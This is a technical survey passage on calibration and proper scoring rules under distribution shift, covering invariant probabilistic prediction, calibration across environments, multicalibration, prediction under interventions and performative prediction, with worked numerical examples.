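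Coverage carries over from the additive case. Let $q_{0.05}$ and $q_{0.95}$ be the quantiles of $\varepsilon$. The interval from $\mu(x) + \sigma(x)q_{0.05}$ to $\mu(x) + \sigma(x)q_{0.95}$ contains the outcome whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between its quantiles, whatever the value of $X$. Its coverage is therefore at least 90% under every intervention on the inputs, and exactly 90% if $\varepsilon$ has a continuous distribution. This is again an average over the new population. (Conformal intervals do not require knowledge of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but their standard guarantee is for new cases from the training distribution.)

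The risk behaves differently. Suppose $\mu(x) = x$, $\sigma(x) = 2^x$ and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal, so each extra unit of smoking doubles the standard deviation of tumours. The table gives the interventional distribution's log score and its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which integrates the Brier scores of the forecasts for "$Y$ is at most $z$" over all thresholds $z$.

| Intervention | Forecast's standard deviation | 90% interval | Coverage | Expected log score | Expected CRPS |
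|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do($X=0$) | 1 | $0 \pm 1.64$ | 90% | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| do($X=1$) | 2 | $1 \pm 3.29$ | 90% | 2.11 | 1.13 |
| do($X=2$) | 4 | $2 \pm 6.58$ | 90% | 2.81 | 2.26 |

The forecast is exactly right in every row, but its risk rises because heavier smokers' tumours are harder to predict. A method that required constant risk would reject the true distribution, as it would with yes-or-no outcomes.

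A different scoring rule would not solve the problem. Henzi and colleagues consider normal noise and let interventions set its mean and spread to any values, each through a separate input. They prove that, in this setting, no strictly proper scoring rule gives the interventional distribution the same risk under all interventions.

No strictly proper scoring rule can give every correct normal forecast the same expected loss. Suppose one did, and call that loss $c$. Draw $m$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draw the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1. A forecaster who sees $m$ and reports the second distribution has expected loss $c$. A forecaster who doesn't see $m$ always reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. That report differs from the true distribution for each $m$, so her expected loss is above $c$ because the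 rule is strictly proper. But averaged over $m$, the outcome is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so her forecast is correct and by assumption her expected loss is exactly $c$, which is a contradiction.

When the noise is additive, the causal average has constant squared error under all interventions on the inputs. A similar guarantee for a whole predictive distribution requires limiting the interventions first.

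### Interventions that leave the log score constant

For each case, the log score of the interventional distribution is the log score of the noise alone plus $\log \sigma(X)$. The expected log score is therefore the same in two environments whenever the average of $\log\sigma(X)$ is the same. This condition depends only on the distribution of the inputs, not on the hidden confounder.

The CRPS is less convenient because each case's score is the noise's score *multiplied* by $\sigma(X)$. Its average depends on how the noise and the inputs vary together, which analysts usually don't know when there is a hidden confounder. Multiplication also gives more weight to cases with a large spread. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) examines how average scores behave when some outcomes are harder to predict than others, and proposes a way to standardize a proper score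 while keeping it proper. For a scale-invariant version of the CRPS, the spread contributes $\tfrac12\log\sigma(X)$ as a separate term, so the condition for the log score works here too.

If the spread is $\sigma(x) = \exp(c^\top x)$, a common choice, the log-score risk is constant under every intervention that leaves the average of $c^\top X$ unchanged. Such an intervention may change the variances and correlations of the inputs, or shift their averages in directions that do not affect the spread. In the smoking example, if $X$ is normal with mean 0 and independent of the noise, raising its variance from 1 to 4 leaves the expected log score at 1.42 but raises the CRPS from 0.72 to 1.47.

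Henzi and colleagues note that a forecast with the right $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but the wrong noise distribution also has a constant expected log score under these interventions. Only the lowest constant score can point to the true distribution. If a model halves every standard deviation in the smoking example, its expected log score is 2.23 whenever the average of $X$ is 0, compared with 1.42 for the true distribution, and its 90% intervals contain only 59% of outcomes.

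### Learning the distribution from several environments

Henzi and colleagues base their method, invariant probabilistic prediction (IPP), on this idea. The analyst chooses a family of forecast distributions with parameters $\theta$ and a strictly proper score. With $R_e(\theta)$ for the average score in environment $e$, IPP minimizes

$$\sum_{e=1}^m w_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda\, D\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big),$$

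where the weights $w_e$ add up to 1 and $D$ is zero only if all the risks are equal. They use equal weights and the variance for $D$, which makes the method a form of V-REx for distributional forecasts.

In the linear system with dust, suppose the two training hospitals have $s^2$ equal to 1 and 4, and the forecasts are normal with mean $bx$ and variance $v$. Without a penalty, the best fit to the pooled data has $b = 1.29$ and $v = 0.71$, and its 90% intervals would cover 62% of tumours at a third hospital with $s^2=25$. The risks at the two training hospitals are equal only if $b=1$, and with $b=1$ the risk is lowest when $v = 1$. A very large penalty therefore recovers the interventional distribution, whose 90% intervals cover 90% of tumours at all three hospitals.

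The choice of $\lambda$ matters in finite samples. Henzi and colleagues recommend the smallest value at which a standard test no longer rejects equal risks across environments at the 5% level. When environments contain few cases, the test may fail to detect unequal risks, so this rule can select too small a $\lambda$. In theory, if $\lambda$ grows slowly enough with the sample size, the estimates converge to the parameters with the lowest equal risk, provided the family contains only one such set.

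Whether those are the true causal parameters depends on the environments. For a linear model with normal variables and $\sigma(x) = \exp(c^\top x)$, the log score identifies the causal parameters if there is no hidden confounding. With confounding and $d$ inputs, one sufficient condition requires at least $d+1$ environments in which the association between inputs and noise differs enough, including one where it partly reverses. The variances and correlations of the inputs may differ between these environments, but their averages may not. An analyst cannot directly check how the association varies, because the noise is unobserved.

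The simulations meet this condition by design. They have five inputs, six environments with between 100 and 1,000 cases each, and a hidden confounder that gives one input a correlation of 0.8 with the noise. Ordinary distributional regression ($\lambda=0$) gave biased estimates of the centre, and the penalty reduced the bias. Its estimates of the spread had little bias, but a moderate penalty made them less variable. Too large a penalty made the estimates of both centre and spread worse. The test-based rule often chose a value of $\lambda$ that gave small estimation errors.

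Henzi and colleagues then tested the forecasts in new environments. When the test data had the same distribution as the pooled training data, unpenalized regression clearly had the better log score. They also tried smaller and larger input variances, new correlations between inputs, and shifts in the average that did not change the spread. Across these interventions, IPP had the lower maximum risk, and with a large penalty and enough data its risk was almost constant. They compared IPP only with unpenalized regression because they knew of no setting that satisfied the assumptions of all the competing methods.

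Henzi and colleagues also applied IPP to single-cell data, where the model may be wrong and the interventions may not act only on the inputs. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others, using ten training environments. In nine of these, with 101 to 552 cells each, experimenters had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to perturb one of the input genes. The tenth had 11,485 cells and no interventions. With equal weights, the smallest environment counts as much as the largest, so a few unusual cells can influence the fit. They report that the method was effective here too. This supports using equal risks as a training aid, but it does not establish coverage in new environments, because the coverage result requires the correct $\mu$, $\sigma$ and noise distribution.

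## Does calibrating across several environments help?

Calibrating a model in several environments at once can expose errors that no single environment reveals. Under strong assumptions, it also prevents the model from relying on unstable features. Without those assumptions, calibration carries over only to mixtures of the environments in the data.

### Calibration measured after a shift

Analysts usually recalibrate a model by fitting a correction to held-out data from the old environment. The standard correction for neural networks, temperature scaling, divides all log-odds by one constant. If the model uses an unstable feature, the right constant differs between environments. Suppose a model predicts disease only from technicians' marks on films, and half the patients are ill. If technicians at one hospital mark 80% of the films from sick patients and 20% of the others, a patient with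 a marked film has an 80% risk of disease. If technicians at a second hospital mark 60% and 40%, the risk is 60%. A model calibrated at the first hospital would need its log-odds divided by 3.4 at the second, and analysts could not estimate that number from the first hospital's data alone.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to this problem in neural networks. Much of the later work tested artificially corrupted images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) instead studied real changes, such as new scanners, regions and tissue stains, using 420 models trained on eight tasks. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated after a shift than networks trained from scratch, but they still benefited from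 a correction.

For a single network, the most effective correction was to add photos of textures, which had nothing to do with the task, to the data used for temperature scaling. About one texture photo for every ten ordinary images worked well. This did at least as well as a method designed for shifts, but it often made calibration worse on the original distribution. The photos may simply make the correction more cautious everywhere. Averaging the forecasts of three networks also improved calibration after a shift, though adding texture photos often harmed the calibration of these averages.

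Calibration error can remain very large after such a correction. *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification* moved a fine-tuned network from controlled images to field photos. The network classified 32% of the field photos correctly, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.365 even after recalibration. Updating the network's internal averages with unlabelled field photos reduced the ECE only to 0.288.

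Language models have similar problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that the models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which calibration was worse on complex or unfamiliar tasks. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested several small open models and found that overconfidence was the main error after a shift and that temperature scaling removed only part of it.

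Newer training methods can help. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. These models had a lower ECE on science and general-knowledge questions than models trained with the competing methods. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted its method in some languages and tested it in others, where the ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. But good calibration on familiar data does not reliably predict which method will transfer. A variant of the same method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the models' own probabilities when it was transferred between mathematics datasets.

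### What a second environment reveals

If heavy smokers have a 90% risk and light smokers a 50% risk, the model that gives all smokers a 70% risk is calibrated while half of them are heavy smokers. After a campaign reduces that share to 10%, the average risk falls to 54% and the model's prediction is 16 points too high. An analyst with outcomes from both periods would notice the error.

A model calibrated in both periods would also be calibrated for every other mix of heavy and light smokers. To see why, let the new population $P$ be a combination $\sum_e c_e P_e$ of the old ones, with weights $c_e$ that add up to 1. Then for every forecast $a$,

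$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-a)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)=a\}\big] = \sum_e c_e\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-a)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)=a\}\big] = 0,$$

because calibration makes each term on the right zero. The symbol $\mathbf 1\{f(X)=a\}$ is 1 for cases with forecast $a$ and 0 for all others. If the weights are positive, $P$ is a mixture. As Wald and colleagues note, the argument works for any linear combination, so some weights may be negative as long as the result is a genuine distribution. A population of heavy smokers only, for instance, is 2.25 times the old population minus 1.25 times the new one.

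Most new environments, like the hospital whose technicians mark every film, are not such combinations. Going beyond these combinations requires an assumption about how environments can differ.

### When calibration removes unstable features

Wald and colleagues analyse a model in which every environment has the same share of sick patients. The features are normally distributed among sick patients and among healthy ones. Some features have the same distributions in every environment, while $d$ *spurious* features have means and covariances that depend on the environment. A linear classifier sums the features with weights $w$ to get a score and converts the score to a probability.

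They prove that if such a classifier is calibrated in more than $2d$ environments in "general position", its weights on all the spurious features are zero. It is then calibrated in every environment of this type, including those with no training data.

The proof compares the score's distribution between environments. In environment $i$, let the score have mean $m_i$ among sick patients, mean $-m_i$ among healthy ones, and variance $v_i$ within each group. If half the patients are sick, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of disease at score $s$ as

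$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid s)}{P(Y=0\mid s)} = \frac{2m_i}{v_i}\,s.$$

The same score therefore corresponds to the same risk everywhere only if $m_i/v_i$ is equal in all environments. Each additional environment adds an equation that the spurious weights must satisfy. A classifier can satisfy a few of these equations by coincidence. For example, suppose the score is a stable symptom plus the amount of marking. At every hospital, the symptom has mean $1$ for sick patients and $-1$ for healthy ones, with variance 1 in both groups.

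| Hospital | Marks: mean, variance | Score: mean, variance | Risk at $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±1, 1 | ±2, 2 | 88% |
| B | ±2, 2 | ±3, 3 | 88% |
| C | ∓1, 1 | 0, 2 | 50% |

A classifier that gives patients with this score a risk of 88% is right at A and B but 38 percentage points too high at C, where healthy patients have more marks. If C had been in the training data, calibration would have ruled out any use of the marks. General position excludes coincidences of this kind. With one spurious feature and three hospitals, the condition holds if the three pairs of mean and variance do not lie on a straight line. Almost every choice of environments meets the condition, but if the points are nearly on a line, detecting the difference may take a very large sample.

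If the spurious features are uncorrelated and equally variable within each environment, the requirement drops to $d+2$ environments, one more than exact invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs. With ten spurious features, that means 12 environments instead of 21.

A second theorem covers a continuous outcome that depends linearly on causal inputs, whose distribution may change between environments. The other inputs include spurious effects of the outcome. A calibrated model must then have the correct causal coefficients and zero weights on the spurious inputs. With 5 causal and 20 spurious inputs, 21 environments are enough if the model is calibrated for both the average and the variance of the outcome, or 27 if it is calibrated only for the average. The environments must also differ enough, and at least two must have different average outcomes.

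These are strong assumptions, and the theorems also require unlimited data. A change in the share of sick patients alone breaks the first theorem's guarantee, because of the base-rate conflict. The theorem also permits a classifier that ignores every feature and always forecasts the base rate. Real datasets seldom have enough environments. In one experiment by Wald and colleagues, the training images come from four hospitals. Under the general theorem, four environments would cover only one spurious feature. Wald and colleagues describe their theory as a motivation for the methods below, not a full justification.

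### Three ways to calibrate across environments

The simplest procedure changes only how the analyst chooses a model. After recalibrating each candidate, the analyst discards those whose accuracy on held-out training data is below some threshold and, from the rest, picks the one with the lowest average ECE across the training environments. On Colored MNIST, the model chosen by accuracy was 85% accurate in training and 11% accurate in the test environment. With the accuracy threshold set slightly below 75%, choosing by ECE raised the test accuracy to 65%. Thresholds above 75% gave much worse results. The experimenters knew that no invariant model could exceed 75% accuracy, but in practice nobody knows this limit.

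A second procedure recalibrates an existing model using isotonic regression, which replaces each forecast with a new value, chosen to minimize the Brier score without reversing the order of any two forecasts. One can fit the regression to the pooled data, but Wald and colleagues propose a robust version that minimizes the largest Brier score among the environments.

This does not necessarily minimize the largest miscalibration. With the earlier X-ray model, a flagged patient has an 80% chance of disease at hospital A and a 50% chance at hospital B. If the hospitals are equally large, pooled isotonic regression gives flagged patients 68%, which is at most 18 points off. The robust version gives them 80%, which is exact at A but 30 points too high at B. A lower value would worsen the Brier score at A, which is already as high as the score at B. Because the Brier score includes how hard the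 outcome is to predict, the robust version can favour one environment for reasons unrelated to calibration.

The third procedure, CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments), changes the network itself. It adds a penalty for miscalibration in each environment to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_e \ell_e(f_\theta) + \lambda\sum_e \frac{1}{m_e^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,k(p_i,p_j).$$

Here $m_e$ is the number of cases in environment $e$, $p_i$ is the network's confidence in the class it predicts for case $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The *kernel* $k(p_i,p_j) = \exp(-2.5(p_i-p_j)^2)$ gives the most weight to pairs with similar confidence. If the network's accuracy at some confidence level is lower than that confidence, many such pairs have gaps between $c$ and $p$ of the same sign and their products add up, while random errors cancel. The ordinary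 loss is still necessary because a constant forecast equal to the base rate can also make the penalty zero.

Wald and colleagues state that the penalty is zero exactly when the classifier is calibrated in every environment. As written, the penalty checks only the confidence in the predicted class. Suppose half the patients get a forecast of 0.9 and all of them fall ill, while the rest get 0.1 and 20% of them fall ill. Confidence in the predicted class is then 0.9 for every patient, and 90% of the predictions are right, so the penalty is zero in a large sample even though both forecasts are ten percentage points too low.

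CLOvE finds the correct digit-only rule in the two-bit example where IRM's gradient penalty leads to a predictor that relies on colour. Overprediction at one forecast value cannot offset underprediction at another, so each environment allows only a few calibrated predictors. Only the digit-only rule and the constant forecast are calibrated in both training environments, and the digit-only rule has the lower ordinary loss.

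The results with real images were less clear. When colour was the stable feature and the digit the unstable one, the CLOvE network with the best training objective came very close to the best invariant classifier. When the digit was the stable feature, the network's mistakes in recognizing digits made it hard for CLOvE to find the best invariant one.

### Better accuracy in new places

Wald and colleagues also tested their methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts. The table gives the accuracy (in %) at classifying land use in later satellite images (FMoW, worst region), detecting tumours at an unseen hospital (Camelyon17), and detecting toxic online comments (CivilComments, averaged over demographic groups).

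| Dataset and training | No calibration | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ordinary | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| FMoW, IRM | 31.3 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Camelyon17, ordinary | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Camelyon17, IRM | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| CivilComments, ordinary | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| CivilComments, IRM | 40.6 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 68.5 |

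Isotonic regression can change accuracy, unlike temperature scaling, because it can move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other.

These are large gains in accuracy, but they don't show that the models' probabilities were right in the new places. The Camelyon17 figures are also uncertain, because they are averages over four runs and the accuracy of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 14 points across runs. The researchers fitted the calibration methods on validation data that the original models had not used for training. CLOvE retrained the top layers of each network on these data, but the comparison includes no network retrained on them with ordinary training. Some of CLOvE's advantage may therefore come from the additional data.

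### Calibration of the IRM variants

Yoshida and Naganuma did measure calibration in new environments, comparing ordinary training with IRMv1 and four variants. On three image datasets, they stopped training at a chosen validation accuracy so that the methods would have similar accuracy in the test environment. They also calculated how much the ECE varied between environments. The table averages the results over the three datasets, with ECE in percentage points.

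| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Variance of ECE across environments | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 77.4 | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 31.1 | 13.8 |
| IB-IRM (compresses the features) | 76.8 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| BIRM (Bayesian) | 75.0 | 20.2 | 11.0 |
| IRM Game | 76.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| PAIR (balances several penalties) | 75.5 | 17.0 | 11.5 |

IRMv1 was less consistent than ordinary training and had a higher test ECE, though on Colored MNIST a stronger IRMv1 penalty improved calibration in the test environment. In Yoshida and Naganuma's averages, IRM Game was slightly more consistent than IB-IRM, although they conclude that IB-IRM was the most consistent method. IB-IRM did have the lowest test ECE, but on PACS its ECE varied more than that of ordinary training. Each result is an average of only three runs.

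The link they report between consistent and good calibration is a pattern in their experiments, not a theorem. Good calibration in every environment does imply consistent calibration, because ECEs that are all close to zero cannot vary much. A plausible explanation for the converse is that networks are often fairly well calibrated where they were trained, so an equal ECE in the test environment will usually be low too.

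### Multicalibration

The methods so far need outcomes from several environments. Multicalibration can protect against some shifts with outcomes from only one. It requires calibration for every weighting $h$ in some class $\mathcal H$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(Y-f(X)) \mid f(X)\big] = 0 \quad\text{for all } h\in\mathcal H.$$

As before, $h$ can single out a group or give some patients more weight than others.

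Under covariate shift, going from the old population to a new one amounts to such a weighting. The right weight is the *density ratio* $h(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, which says how much more common patients with inputs $x$ have become. In the smoking example it is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for heavy smokers and $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for light ones. The weighted error of the 70% forecast on the *old* data is

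$$0.5\times0.2\times(0.9-0.7) + 0.5\times1.8\times(0.5-0.7) = -0.16,$$

which is exactly its error after the campaign. A model that passes the test for this $h$ would be calibrated after the campaign, although nobody has yet observed any outcomes from that period.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use this idea to estimate averages in new populations. The usual method, propensity scoring, reweights the old data using a model of how the new population differs from the old one, so each new population requires a new model. A multicalibrated predictor is fitted only once, and the average of its forecasts over unlabelled cases from a new population estimates the average outcome there. According to Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Kim and colleagues show that the predictor stays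 calibrated in every population whose density ratio is in $\mathcal H$.

A rich enough class can also make the predictor nearly as accurate as the best possible one after a covariate shift, but Wu and colleagues' theorem guarantees this only when the calibration error is extremely small. If the predictor makes ten distinct forecasts, keeping its mean squared error within 0.03 of the lowest possible requires, under the theorem, a squared calibration error below about $4\times10^{-17}$.

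Covariate shift is often only part of the problem. *Beyond reweighting* examined 13 groups of participants from several studies that tested the same four hypotheses and found that differences in who participated did not sufficiently explain the differences in results.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

To cover changes in the outcome's relation to the inputs, Wu and colleagues let the weights depend on the outcome too. For environment $e$, the weight is

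$$h_e(x,y) = \frac{p_e(x,y)}{p_{\text{pooled}}(x,y)} = \frac{P(e\mid x,y)}{P(e)},$$

which says how much more likely than usual a case with these inputs and this outcome is to come from that environment. Calibration on the pooled data with this weight is the same as calibration in environment $e$. Calibration across several environments is therefore a special case of multicalibration, with one weight per environment.

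The link also holds approximately. If the squared calibration error is at most $\alpha$ for the density ratio of some new distribution, then no function applied to the forecasts can reduce the mean squared error there by more than $2\sqrt\alpha$. This limit is 0.02 when $\alpha = 0.0001$ and 0.2 when $\alpha = 0.01$. A limit of 0.2 is almost useless, because forecasting 0.5 for every patient guarantees a Brier score of 0.25.

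Requiring calibration under more weights protects against more shifts, but fewer predictors can meet the requirement. The true risk $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ always meets it when the weights depend only on the inputs, but there may be no predictor that meets it when they depend on the outcome. For example, if the weight $h$ is 1 for patients who fall ill and 0 for everyone else, a calibrated predictor would have to identify in advance exactly who will fall ill.

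Wu and colleagues also prove that any weighting for which a predictor is calibrated is a linear combination of density ratios of distributions where that predictor is already the best function of its own output. An analyst therefore still has to specify the possible shifts, by collecting data from different environments or making assumptions. The paper's training method, MC-Pseudolabel, reportedly outperformed existing methods at predicting poverty, income and power consumption.

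### The cost in data

A constant forecast equal to the base rate is calibrated, so getting the ECE below $\varepsilon$ takes only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, enough to estimate that rate. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration can require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases if the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly a million cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. More cases are needed because a suitable collection of groups forces the predictor to estimate the risk at many different input values. This can happen even when the risk rises steadily with a single input variable. Methods that reach this rate use some randomness in their forecasts.

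With a fixed number of groups, the amount of data needed again grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$. One can divide the population into cells by the combination of groups each person belongs to, and forecast the average outcome in each. But 20 overlapping groups can create about a million cells, so the constant multiplying $1/\varepsilon^2$ may be very large.

Forecasts that include more than an average need even more cases. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) studies forecasts with several parts, where later parts depend on earlier ones, as the definition of a variance depends on an average. Its two-part examples need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ cases, and its three-part example needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$. That is about 10,000 and 100,000 cases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and about 100 million and 10 billion at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

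## Which probability should be calibrated when someone acts on the forecast?

The outcome rate that a forecast should match depends on what people do with the forecast. Suppose similar patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack without a drug and a 20% risk with it. If doctors used to give the drug to half of these patients at random, about 30% had a heart attack, so a forecast of 30% is calibrated on the past data. That forecast is 10 percentage points too high if doctors now give everyone the drug, and 10 points too low if they give it to no one.

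The 30% is the risk under past practice. With $A$ for the treatment, it mixes the risks under the two options in the proportions in which doctors used to choose them:

$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\sum_a P(A=a\mid X)\,P(Y=1\mid A=a,X)=0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.2.$$

The 40% and 20% are values of $P(Y=1\mid \mathrm{do}(A=a),X)$, the risk if someone sets the treatment to $a$. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs these two numbers, while a hospital planning its beds needs the 30% if it expects doctors to prescribe as before. The model leaves out the treatment, which is a causal parent of the outcome, so $X$ is not an invariant set once doctors change how they prescribe.

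Using the wrong probability can change decisions. US guidelines recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, for certain patients whose risk of cardiovascular disease *without* statins exceeds 7.5%. Suppose a patient's risk is 9% without statins and 6% with them, and 60% of similar patients in the data took them. A model calibrated on those data gives a risk of 7.2%, so the patient misses out on a drug that the guidelines recommend.

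### Predicting the risk under a chosen treatment

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, define the target as a patient's risk of an event within a given time if the patient followed a stated treatment strategy, such as never starting a drug. Ordinary records contain each patient's outcome only under the treatment that the patient actually received. Estimating the target from such records requires three assumptions:

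- *No unmeasured confounding*: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who got the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it.
- *Overlap*: every kind of patient had some chance of getting the treatment in question.
- *Consistency*: patients who received a treatment had the outcome that they would have had if someone had assigned it to them.

Doctors rarely treat at random. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients are severe cases, with a risk of 60% untreated and 30% treated, and half are mild cases, with risks of 20% and 10%. The averages are still 40% and 20%. But doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and only 20% of the mild ones, so the untreated patients are mostly mild:

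| Untreated patients | Number | Events | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| severe | 100 | 60 | 5 | 500 | 300 |
| mild | 400 | 80 | 1.25 | 500 | 100 |

The event rate is 28% (140 in 500) among untreated patients and 26% among treated patients, so a drug that halves the risk appears to lower it by only 2 percentage points.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. It counts each patient as one divided by the probability of getting the treatment that the patient got. An untreated severe case had a 20% chance of going untreated and so counts as five patients. The weighted rate is 400 in 1,000, which is the correct 40%. In general,

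$$P(Y=1\mid \mathrm{do}(A=a),X^*)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{A=a\}}{P(A=a\mid X)}\,Y\;\Big|\;X^*\right],$$

where $X$ includes everything needed to remove the confounding and $X^*$ contains the inputs of the model. As Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, point out, $X^*$ can be smaller than $X$. Severity might come from a scan that only the study could afford. Without the scan, a forecast of 40% for every untreated patient is calibrated, although no patient has exactly that risk.

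The same weights can be used to check calibration. The analyst groups patients by forecast risk and compares the average forecast in each group with the weighted event rate among those who followed the strategy. This check is valid even if the prediction model is wrong. An unweighted check can make the wrong model look better. In a simulation by Boyer and colleagues, a treatment lowered the outcome by 3 units and about half the cases received it. On the outcomes as they occurred, an ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 2.9 and a weighted regression had one of 5.5. When no one was treated, the errors were 3.6 and 1.0, respectively.

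When treatment can start at any time, Keogh and van Geloven follow patients only while they adhere to the strategy, and weight those who remain by the inverse of their probability of having remained. A simpler check, which uses only patients who followed the strategy throughout, is biased. Suppose the strategy is never to take the drug. A patient who dies in the first month can no longer start it and stays in the sample, while a patient who starts it in the sixth month is excluded. Deaths are therefore overrepresented in the sample, which makes accurate forecasts of the risk of death look too low.

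### When an assumption fails

If the records omit severity, every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of treatment, so all the weights are equal and the check gives an untreated risk of 28%. The correct forecast of 40% then looks 12 points too high, a forecast of 28% looks perfectly calibrated, and no one could detect the mistake from the records alone.

What counts as confounding depends on the exact intervention. Knudsen, Rytgaard and Martinussen (2026), in *Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models*, distinguish between changing when patients get a treatment and changing which one they get. In one of their examples, cancer patients may need a procedure to help them swallow. An unrecorded illness that hastens both the procedure and death would bias an estimate of the effect of earlier procedures, but not an estimate of the effect of using a stent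 rather than another procedure, provided that the illness does not influence which procedure doctors choose.

Poor overlap between treated and untreated patients makes estimates of untreated risk erratic. If 500 of 1,000 patients are severe cases and doctors treat 99% of them, only five severe cases go untreated, and each counts as 100 patients in the weighted estimate. One more event among those five raises the weighted event rate by ten percentage points. If doctors treat every severe case, the data contain no information about the risk those patients would face without treatment.

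Consistency fails if "treated" covers several things. Suppose half the patients prescribed a drug soon stop taking it and have a 30% risk, while the rest have a 10% risk. The 20% average risk among treated patients is then wrong for a clinic that makes sure its patients take the drug.

The analyst also has to estimate the weights. In another simulation by Boyer and colleagues, the true Brier score without treatment was 0.211, but using a wrong model of who gets treated gave an estimate of 0.221. A *doubly robust* estimate, which combines the weights with a model of the outcome, was nearly exact as long as one of the two models was right. They leave a doubly robust version of the calibration curve to future work.

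Keogh and van Geloven also ran simulations with too little overlap, unmeasured confounding or a wrong model for the weights. The resulting bias was modest for measures of ranking but sometimes larger for calibration. It was still smaller than the bias of the simpler check in 110 of 128 comparisons.

### Two applications

Keogh and van Geloven applied their method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The models predict a patient's risk of this outcome if they get a transplant now and if they never get one. These predictions could help decide who receives an available liver.

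| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed rate divided by predicted risk | 0.983 | 1.060 |
| C-index (a version of AUROC for survival times) | 0.749 | 0.561 |

The observed rates here are weighted. Both averages are within one percentage point of the prediction, but low predicted risks tended to be too low and high ones too high. The model for transplant recipients ranked them by risk barely better than chance. The test was also easier than one in a new population. Many patients contributed several records, and the researchers split the data by record, so some people were in both the development and validation data.

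Boyer and colleagues used data from 4,149 participants in a US study to predict the risk of cardiovascular disease without statins. Some participants started statins during the ten years of follow-up. The ordinary model generally underestimated the risk without statins, and the weighted model was better calibrated. But three estimates of the weighted model's Brier score without statins ranged from 0.085 to 0.099. These estimates should be about the same if the models used to compute them are correct, so at least one of those models is probably wrong.

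### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far, the treatment has not depended on the model's prediction. In *performative prediction*, the forecast influences the outcome. For example, in the prediction-intervention games described above, customers install safety features to get a cheaper insurance quote. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a lender that charges an applicant more because of a high predicted risk of default, and the extra cost causes the default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) begins its formal account with a map from the parameters $\theta$ of a deployed model to the resulting data distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$.

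There may then be no correct forecast. Suppose doctors give the heart drug to everyone whose forecast is above 30%. Patients with a forecast above 30% are treated, and 20% of them have a heart attack. With a forecast of 30% or less they go untreated, and 40% have one. If the hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's outcomes, the forecast will keep alternating between 40% and 20%.

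Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a model *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would not change it, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces. In the example, no forecast is stable. The forecast with the best Brier score is just above 30%, which gets the patients treated but overstates their risk by ten points.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that a forecast can stay correct when someone acts on it if the model gives one forecast per action. "40% without the drug, 20% with it" is correct whatever the doctor does next. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else confounds the two. They prove that these conditions are also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists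 when only the causal graph is known. If patients who hear "40%" also change their diet, the forecast has to specify the diet as well as the drug.

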